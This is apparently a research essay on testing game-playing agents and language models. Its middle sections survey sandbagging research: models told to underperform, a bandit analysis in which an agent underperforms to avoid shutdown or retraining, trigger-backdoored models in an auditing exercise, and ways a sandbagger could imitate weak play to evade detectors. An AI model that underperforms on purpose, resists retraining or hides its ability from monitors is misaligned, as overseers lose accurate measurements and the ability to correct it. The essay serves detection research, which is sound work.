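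That conclusion depends on the map being the model's own. The probe identified only about 70% of squares correctly, and a faulty map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the map did (about 87% versus 83%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe blurring the locations of the agent and the goal, which their method then reduced to single squares. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the map did better than the real maze. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct, whether or not the model considered those squares.

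The experimenters also tried to change the model's moves by replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe read its map, had no effect. The moves changed only when the experimenters replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the text describing the maze or just before the model's answer. The map may therefore reflect information that the model holds but does not use to choose its move.

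## Agents that may play badly on purpose

Control positions help much less against a *sandbagging* agent, which deliberately underperforms on a test of ability, because they only work if the agent has no reason to play badly in them. An agent that collects counters still makes the winning move from heaps of 1, 1 and 5. But a sandbagger aims to lower its test result, so it has a reason to lose from those heaps too, and from any other position it expects to count toward the result.

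Suppose a sandbagger can solve every position in the test but deliberately gets 40% of the control positions and 40% of the contrast positions wrong. The tester sees equal error rates and concludes that the agent is weak. *Propensities Please* (2026), which tests whether language models hide their abilities, points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below a level of ability that the tester may not know.

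### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with *malingerers*, people who fake memory loss or a disability. One of their tools is the forced-choice test, in which the person has to pick between a right answer and a wrong one, guessing if necessary. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains that people with a genuine impairment score about as well as someone guessing. Malingerers who avoid the right answers score worse, which requires some knowledge of the right answers.

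*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. In more than 10 trials, Tsuji showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more, and he chose the wrong set every time. Someone guessing would be wrong 10 times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

A score well below chance is strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out. Orthey and colleagues note that many malingerers answer at random on purpose, so the test misses them. Others realize what the test is for. According to *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, the method works only if people believe the task is hard, and 48% of US lawyers think they should tell clients about psychological tests.

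### One winning move or one losing move

Most game positions offer more than two moves, so the chance of losing by guesswork depends on how many of them lose. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 allow 12 moves, of which only one wins. An agent that picks uniformly at random misses it 11 times out of 12. Even if an agent misses the winning move in 35 such positions in a row, a guesser would do the same with probability

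(11/12)³⁵ ≈ 0.048

which is only just below the usual 5% limit. Now suppose that 11 of the 12 moves are safe and one loses. A guesser picks the losing move in two such positions running with probability 1/144, or 0.7%.

Another way to see the difference is to compare a guesser with an agent that always loses on purpose.

| Position with 12 moves | Chance that a guesser loses | Evidence from each losing move |
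|---|---|---|
| One winning move | 11/12 | 1.09 times as likely from the deliberate loser |
| One losing move | 1/12 | 12 times as likely from the deliberate loser |

Knife-edge positions with a single winning move are therefore a poor choice for this test. Nim is of little use because its only won position with exactly one losing move is a single heap of two. Chess endgames are a better source of positions with only one wrong move. Anderson and colleagues' data include some, and a tablebase can confirm that every other move keeps the result.

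A careful sandbagger could still avoid detection by playing safely in these positions and losing in the ones where most moves lose. Its record would then look like that of an ordinary weak player.

### Choosing a baseline

Real weak players don't choose moves uniformly at random. For example, Zhou and Riis's Nim network put nearly all its probability on one losing move. A chess beginner may well take a piece whenever possible, so if the one losing move is a capture, an honest beginner could choose it most of the time.

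Let *r* be the probability that an honest weak player picks the losing move. The table shows how many losing moves in a row the tester needs to see before the probability that an honest weak player would make them all falls below 1%, assuming the positions are independent.

| *r* | Losing moves in a row | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.97% |

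The tester should therefore measure *r*. Suitable agents for comparison are earlier saved versions of the same network, if their training rewarded only winning, and an honest agent with a small search budget. These agents should be about as weak as the suspect appears to be. The best test positions are those where they hardly ever pick the losing move.

Clinicians also use baselines other than guessing. In the Test of Memory Malingering, people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. A guesser scores 18 or less only about 3% of the time, so a below-chance rule would flag only very low scores. But *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* gives a cut-off of 45, because the task is easier than it looks and malingerers wrongly assume that impaired people can't do it. A simple checkmate in one could serve the same purpose in chess if honest weak agents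 reliably find it.

Even a score far below the right baseline doesn't prove that an agent is playing badly on purpose. A program that reads its value network's estimates with the wrong sign will consistently choose bad moves, even though it has access to the right answers and its goal is to win. This is a real-life version of Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly wrong planner, and the tester has to check the code for such bugs.

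### Small language models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the below-chance test on three small language models. Cacioli pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects, under four sets of instructions. Every question had ten options, so a uniform guesser would score 10%.

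One instruction to the models was to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Cacioli had decided to continue with the method only if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%, but none did.

| Model | Answers unchanged by the instruction to underperform | Lowest accuracy when told to underperform | Lowest accuracy when told to pick the least likely answer |
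|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62–88% | 26.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61–89% | 22.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26–51% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to do worse. Llama followed it, but by favouring certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding right answers. It chose E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points after the instruction.

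The last column shows that Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when told to pick the least likely answer. Both scored clearly below chance in economics, though neither did in law, and only about 167 questions per subject used that instruction. So both models had the ability that the below-chance test is meant to detect, but they didn't use it when told to underperform.

The wording may be partly responsible. A model that perfectly imitated a much weaker one would score at chance or a little above, so following the instructions did not require a lower score. Cacioli also acknowledges that larger models might underperform in a different way.

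The original experiment always listed the options in the same order. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, shuffled them and also found that the answers followed position. Someone who gives a language model a list of legal chess moves should likewise shuffle the list and repeat the test. If the model keeps choosing the fifth move, whichever move that is, it isn't avoiding the best one. A shift towards certain positions can reveal that the model has changed its behaviour, but the follow-up warns that a sophisticated sandbagger could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of an honest model.

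### When a low score pays

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out when a reward-maximizing agent should underperform. A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice between actions with uncertain rewards. Their agent takes 50 tests of its dangerous abilities and chooses one of five actions in each. Each test scores from 0 to 90 points, which are also the agent's reward. The strongest action averages 78.4 points and the weakest 2.4.

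If the running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut the agent down or retrain it, and it loses everything it has earned. Otherwise they release it, and it can use its strongest action freely for a further period.

Suppose the agent has 150 points before the last test, the threshold is 200, and the free period lasts 100 steps. That period is worth 100 × 78.4 = 7,840 points. Dyer and colleagues' score distributions then give the following values.

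| Action in the last test | Chance of release | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 10% | About 800 |
| Weakest | 97% | About 7,750 |

The agent should therefore choose its weakest action, even though it knows which one scores best. In simulations with a threshold of 1,000, the optimal agent used its strongest action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests before switching to weaker ones. It switched sooner with a threshold of 200.

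Dyer and colleagues then designed a test that uses only the sequence of scores **r**. It calculates the ratio

f₁(**r**) / f₀(**r**)

where f₀ is the probability of those scores from an optimal sandbagger and f₁ their probability from an incompetent agent, which always uses the weakest action. If the ratio is above a chosen limit, the tester concludes that the agent is incompetent.

A single score of 90 has a 75% probability under the strongest action and a 1% probability under the weakest. If the sandbagger would have used its strongest action at that point, the score multiplies the odds of sandbagging over incompetence by 75. But once the sandbagger has switched to its weakest action, every score is equally likely under both explanations, so further scores don't change the odds.

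The tester can clear a sandbagger by mistake or accuse an honestly weak agent, and moving the limit makes one error rarer and the other more common. Dyer and colleagues therefore plotted the whole trade-off, using 10,000 simulated score sequences for each explanation. With a threshold of 500 points, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly, however long the free period was. With a threshold of 100, it became almost useless as the free period grew, because the sandbagger had to use its weakest action nearly all the time. (The paper is inconsistent about how long that period has to be.)

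These are good results for a tester who knows every score distribution and has only two explanations to consider. An honest agent of moderate ability, such as one that always chooses the action averaging 25 points, fits neither explanation. Dyer and colleagues add that an agent might anticipate the test and sandbag in some other way.

The model does suggest an experiment for games, in which the consequences of a good score change but the positions stay the same. *Propensities Please* describes a similar setup in which experimenters told a language model to underperform covertly on tests of dangerous capabilities. In some runs, a note then said that the model had answered 10 questions correctly and would lose some of its abilities if it answered any more correctly. A wrong answer counted as sandbagging only if a second model read the full transcript and judged the answer deliberate.

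An honest weak player should do about equally well on chess positions with and without such a note. If the agent plays worse when the note is present, sandbagging becomes more likely. If its play doesn't change, the agent may be honest, but it may also disbelieve the note or be underperforming in both conditions.

### An auditing exercise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two research partners. One team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on at least one task unless their input contained a hidden trigger, and their better performance with the trigger proved that they had the ability. The other three were benign, though two of those had odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

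A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. It could compare each model with a smaller one that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes to detect signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

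| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when guessing by coin toss would have averaged two and a half. In the first phase it accused all three benign models of sandbagging, and in its report it called Cedar the only model fit for deployment. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

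One task was noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, where the model had to win or draw. The small reference model succeeded 97% of the time, better than some larger models, so honest models could look suspiciously weak beside it. In the first phase, the team estimated an 80% chance that Baobab was sandbagging at this game, 90% for Maple and 20% for Cedar. Of the three, only Cedar was sandbagging.

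The most effective method was to train each model on one correct demonstration of the task. This fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers, though the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's task, so the result for Oak came from later analysis. Some benign models also improved. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always gave the same replies and a model could repeat the demonstrated game. Anyone using this method on a game should vary the opponent's replies or test on new positions.

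The probes correctly singled out Cedar, but the team didn't consider them reliable. The probes had also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. In noughts and crosses, they indicated more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered, and Taylor and colleagues could not explain why.

Asking the models didn't help either. *Did you lie?* (2026) later asked two ordinary Llama models, which had not been trained to sandbag, 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The larger model falsely confessed on three questions and the smaller one on six.

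Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from a single detection team and only ten models, including five from an easier trial round. Both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same original model, and every task had a clear right answer. The sandbaggers also underperformed by trained habit. A model that had to work out when and how to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also resist attempts to restore its performance. In a commentary, Taylor and Bloom say the exercise may therefore have been unrealistically hard for the detection team in some ways and unrealistically easy in others.

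### What failure says about ability

Yew was in fact the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected it to be stronger, so it found Yew's weakness suspicious. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general reason for such mistakes, based on what an agent can tell apart.

Mahran groups all the inputs that look the same to an agent. These groups form the agent's *partition*, and the agent has to give the same reply to every input in a group. If two inputs are in the same group but no reply is right for both, the agent must get at least one wrong.

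In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3. If the heap of 5 is replaced by a heap of 6, the only winning move is to take one counter from the heap of 3. An agent that can't tell 5 from 6 has to play the same move in both positions, so it will lose at least one of them against perfect play.

An agent that can't tell these positions apart is incompetent at them, but losing from one doesn't show that an agent can't tell them apart. It may see the difference but be unable to calculate the nim-sum, or it may have calculated it and chosen to lose. The below-chance test works because it measures whether an agent can distinguish the positions instead of whether it wins. If the losing move changes from one position to the next and an agent always finds it, the agent must be able to tell those positions apart.

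Mahran also proves that a sharper agent can exactly copy the behaviour of a weaker one, in which case no behavioural test can tell them apart. The proof assumes that the agent carries nothing over from one test to the next, and it doesn't show that a real agent could work out what to imitate.

A detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment can flag honest weak agents and miss a sandbagger that imitates weakness well. Mahran therefore recommends including a group of honest agents that are as weak as the sandbaggers pretend to be, and measuring how often the detector flags them.

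To detect an exact imitation, the tester has to look inside the agent or change it. With a game engine, the tester could check whether the search rated the best move highest before the program played another. With a language model, the tester could add random noise to the parameters, which may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability. According to Mahran, Tice and colleagues used noise to raise the scores of models told to underperform in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The effect was much weaker in the auditing exercise. At the best noise level, Cedar and Oak scored on average 1.09 times their normal result where they were sandbagging and 1.04 times where they weren't.

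Testers often lack the access that methods like these need. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside organisations can't always train the models they evaluate.

### Developers' reports in 2026

Researchers have seen models underperform in constructed scenarios. Mahran mentions a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appear to have underperformed without being told to pursue any particular goal. The developers' statements from 2026 are less clear.

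The closest case involves Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). According to a summary by hugobowne, the model found a way to exploit a task, considered several results, and submitted one that looked less suspicious. It deliberately chose a less impressive result, but its stated reason was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to seem less capable.

Anthropic asked another model to look for refusals and deliberate inaccuracy in 1,000 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Cedar evaded this kind of transcript reading. In July, Anthropic reported that it had found no sandbagging when monitoring Claude Opus 5 in internal use, which is mildly reassuring, although internal use is not a capability test.

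OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Transformer, says of covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra is sabotaging its own work on safety tasks it dislikes. His worry is an informed suspicion rather than a documented case. A later revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

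## Whether test positions predict play in whole games

A tester may correctly explain an agent's moves in chosen positions and still not know how the agent plays ordinary games. Some mistakes don't change the result of a game, the agent may have to find several more correct moves after a winning move to win, and the chosen positions may be unlike any the agent normally reaches.

### More correct moves, fewer wins

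In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2017) found that the more accurate of two agents won less often. The agents played one of the *Erdős-Selfridge-Spencer games*, two-player games in which a simple sum identifies the best move.

The board has levels numbered from 0 to *K*. On each turn, the attacker splits the remaining pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches level *K*, and the defender wins by destroying all the pieces first.

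If the defender chose sets by tossing a coin, a piece on level *i* would reach the top with probability 2^−(*K*−*i*), because it would have to survive *K* − *i* turns. Adding this up over all the pieces gives the *potential* of the position:

φ = Σ *n*ᵢ · 2^−(*K*−*i*)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of pieces on level *i*. The defender can force a win if the potential is below 1, and otherwise the attacker can. The best defence is to destroy the set with the higher potential. The surviving set then has at most half the total, and moving up a level doubles its potential, so the total stays below 1. A piece on the top level would be worth 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there.

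Here are two choices for the defender when *K* = 3.

| First set | Second set | Potential after destroying the first | Potential after destroying the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces on level 1 (½) | Three pieces on level 0 (⅜) | ¾, defender wins | 1, attacker wins |
| One piece on level 1 (¼) | One piece on level 0 (⅛) | ¼, defender wins | ½, defender wins |

Destroying the first set is correct in both rows. A defender who simply destroyed the larger number of pieces would get the first row wrong and lose. Raghu and colleagues call this a *fatal mistake*, because it turns a forced win into a forced loss. A wrong choice in the second row also lowers the defender's accuracy, but it does not change the result. (A wider category, *terminal mistakes*, also includes losing choices after an attacker with a forced win has split the pieces badly.)

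The experimenters trained one defender by reinforcement learning, so it learned from the results of its games. They saved every state it encountered and trained a second network of the same design to predict the correct choice in those states. This supervised agent made fewer mistakes than the reinforcement-learning agent, but more of them were fatal, and it won fewer games, especially on boards with many levels.

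As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose that games last 20 turns. One agent errs on 5% of turns, and a fifth of its errors are fatal. Another errs on 10% of turns, but only one in 50 of its errors is fatal. The first agent avoids fatal errors in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its games, and the second in 0.998²⁰, or 96%.

The supervised agent lost games because it made fatal mistakes. It may have made them because it had learned from states that the other agent reached, and its own choices led it to different ones.

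This was an early experiment with small networks. More recently, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-type agents' moves in their own games with their moves in sampled positions, using Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. An exact solver checked the moves. Some agents had also learned from the solver's answers during training, and these are labelled "assisted" in the table.

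| Game | Agent | Best moves in its own games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| | Assisted | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| | Assisted | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| | Assisted | 100% | 82.9% |

In five of the six rows, the agent did better in its own games than on random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that the assisted agent on the larger Chomp board is brittle in positions that perfect play may never reach. Each figure for random positions comes from only 34 to 56 positions, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The Connect Four solver also ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the "mistakes" there may be moves that still win, but more slowly. Still, the table is a good reason not to treat a score on set-up positions as an estimate of accuracy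 in ordinary play.

### Winning after the first move

Most knife-edge tests score a single move. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tests the play that follows. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, appeared in October 2026 and uses 119 composed endgames from xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Red can force checkmate in each, usually within 9 plies and always within 11. These wins are well supported but not proven, since the evidence comes from limited searches, mostly by a strong engine, and a manual check.

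Twelve language models each played every position three times as Red, nearly always with a strong engine defending. In the main setting, the models received the current board and a list of legal moves on every turn.

| Model | Played the reference first move | Won the game |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 26.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9% | 9.0% |

A random legal first move would have matched the reference move 3.3% of the time, so the models clearly did better than chance. But they won only 13.9% of the games they began with the reference move. They won 0.8% of the other games, some of which may have begun with a different winning move.

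The average success rate fell from 11.1% when checkmate was 5 plies away to 1.8% when it was 11 plies away. Results also varied between attempts. Gemini won at least once from 46 positions but all three games from only seven of them.

Chai and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that a language model proposes moves from patterns it learned in training, without checking each continuation against the best defence. The other is that the models had to supply the opponent's replies themselves when they used a tool to try out a line of play before moving. The tool checked whether the moves were legal. When a model then played the first move of a legal line, the real defender's reply differed from the one the model had supplied in 49.3% of the cases that could be compared. Even so, on positions that GPT-5.5 had already won at least once, its success rate was 39.7% with the tool and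 25.4% without it.

Two faults in the benchmark make the exact win rates less reliable. Because of a bug, the information given to the models said that no move gave check, even when one did. The engine also could not load two of the positions, so these had a simpler defender, and they account for 39 of the 178 wins.

For a knife-edge test, these results mean that a correct first move is weak evidence that the agent has worked out the win. A model may play that move because it resembles a familiar pattern. An agent trying to lose could also get the first move right and lose later, which a one-move test would miss.

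### How errors add up

If an agent needs *n* correct moves in a row and finds each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 95% accuracy and 10 necessary moves, that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so an agent that looks nearly perfect one move at a time fails in about 40% of these games. To succeed in 95% of them, it would need to find each move 99.5% of the time.

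The success rate depends heavily on whether the agent's errors are independent. If they all fell in the same 5% of games, the agent would succeed in the other 95%. If no game contained more than one error, the ten 5% chances of error would add up to 50%, and the agent would succeed in only half its games. An agent with an average accuracy of 95% could therefore have any success rate from 50% to 95%.

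In Kong and colleagues' results on the 9×10 Chomp board, the assisted agent chose correctly in 94.8% of the winning positions it met, about 19 per game. If its errors were independent, roughly 37% of games would have no mistakes. The actual figure was 57%, so the errors were concentrated in fewer games.

The formula is less accurate for XiangqiBench. A win in 9 plies takes five moves by Red. If Gemini had found each move at its 45.1% rate for first moves, it would have won about 2% of such games, far below its overall win rate of 22.1%. Chai and colleagues note that errors are not independent and that wins are concentrated in particular positions. Later moves may also be easier to find, since a forcing attack leaves fewer possibilities. A tester should therefore have the agent play the whole line instead of estimating the result from its first move.

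### Rare positions and unfamiliar ones

Large gaps between the best and second-best moves occur in real chess games. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (Barthelemy, 2023) used Stockfish to measure these gaps in about 100 games between people and 100 between engines. The typical gap was around 10 centipawns, or a tenth of a pawn. The fitted curve implies that gaps above 100 centipawns are about one seventh as common as gaps above 10. Ding Liren faced one large gap, of 77 centipawns, on his 13th move in the second game of the 2023 World Championship, and he played neither of the two best moves.

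These figures don't measure how common knife-edge positions are, because a gap of one pawn in an engine's evaluation may not change the result. Many large gaps also occur where the best move is easy to see. After an opponent captures a piece, for example, recapturing is often far better than any other move. Barthelemy left exchanges out of the fitted curve for this reason, and a tester who samples positions by gap alone will collect many of them.

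Obvious moves like these may help explain why people do better when the gap is large. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) found this both in championship games and among online players rated below 1500. When the gap was larger than average, the winners of championship games found the engine's best move more than 90% of the time from about the tenth move onwards. Their accuracy over all positions was significantly lower. People do worse when blunder potential is high, so a tester cannot assume that knife-edge positions are harder or easier than the rest of the game.

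How often such positions occur also depends on who is playing. Chacoma and Billoni simulated games of random legal moves and found that the gaps were distributed differently than in human games. A frequency measured in human games may therefore be wrong for a particular agent.

Composed positions may also be unlike anything the agent has met before. Zahavy and colleagues collected a second set of puzzles besides the fortresses, each requiring several correct moves. AlphaZero solved 11.76% of them at first and 76.47% after practising from the puzzles' starting positions. When it could also practise from positions partway through the solutions, it solved 88.23%. People had composed these puzzles to trick computers, and AlphaZero had probably not seen similar positions in self-play, so its original failures are weak evidence of how it plays an ordinary game.

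Even a simple position can be unfamiliar. Raghu and colleagues offered their trained defenders a choice between a set with one piece and an empty set. Destroying the piece wins at once, but the defenders sometimes preferred to destroy the empty set, more often on boards with more levels. An attacker who splits the pieces evenly offers this choice only when one piece is left, so the defenders may rarely have seen it, though Raghu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

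A tester can partly control for unfamiliarity by composing the control positions in the same way as the contrast positions. If both sets look equally strange and the agent fails only where the objectives disagree, unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the failures.

### The case for rare positions

A defender of these tests could reply that rare decisive positions are where agents with different objectives choose different moves, so even thousands of ordinary positions might reveal nothing about an agent's objective. Fatal mistakes also support this reply, since a few moves decided the results and overall accuracy did not reveal them.

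The reply gives a convincing reason to use such positions, but it does not show how much a deviation matters in practice or fully answer the problem of unfamiliarity. In a position unlike any in training, the agent's choice may depend on how its network happens to extrapolate, and the objective that seems to explain the choice may not affect its ordinary play.

The tester can look for the same preference in the more familiar positions of ordinary games. Many Nim positions have three winning moves, and an agent that gives some weight to collecting counters should favour the one that collects the most. The rival objective becomes more plausible if the agent shows this preference in ordinary games as well as in composed positions. The tester should be more cautious about inferring that objective from a preference that appears only in composed positions.

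### Sampling from the agent's own games

A better way to find out how far a result applies is to take positions from games that the agent has actually played.

1. Have the agent play many games from the normal start, with its usual settings and the kind of opponent it will normally face.
2. Pick one of the agent's turns at random from each game, because positions from the same game are often similar.
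3. Solve each position under every candidate objective. Record how many are contrast positions, how many are controls, and how many the tester could not solve.
4. Run the agent several times from each contrast and control position, supplying the earlier moves if its network uses them.
5. Continue the game many times from the agent's move, and equally often from the best move.

Suppose the tester samples 10,000 games, in which the agent makes about 40 moves each, and finds 20 contrast positions. That is one in 500 turns, or 0.08 per game. The agent deviates in three of the 20. It goes on to win 70% of the continued games after its own move and 95% after the best move. The estimated cost is then

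0.08 × (3/20) × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.003

or three wins in every 1,000 games. The same agent might deviate in 40% of composed positions, and both figures would be correct. The estimate is rough, because three deviations in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. If the tester finds no contrast positions at all in 10,000 games, they probably make up fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the agent's turns.

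The result of the continued games depends on the opponent. In Kong and colleagues' Connect Four games, a player in a theoretically lost position still won 14.4% of the time when the standard agent played both sides. A perfect opponent takes full advantage of a deviation, so games against a typical opponent better show how much it usually hurts the player's result. The agent's own skill can also depend on the opponent. Raghu and colleagues' defenders did well against the optimal attacker they had trained with, but worse against a weaker attacker that split the pieces unevenly.

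This design answers only part of the objection. In chess, the tester can usually prove the best move only near the end of the game, so the sample leaves out most openings and middlegames. An opponent can also steer the game into positions that rarely occur in ordinary play, as the adversary did when it got KataGo to build circular groups. A low frequency in the sample is therefore reassuring only if the agent's future opponents resemble those in the sampled games.
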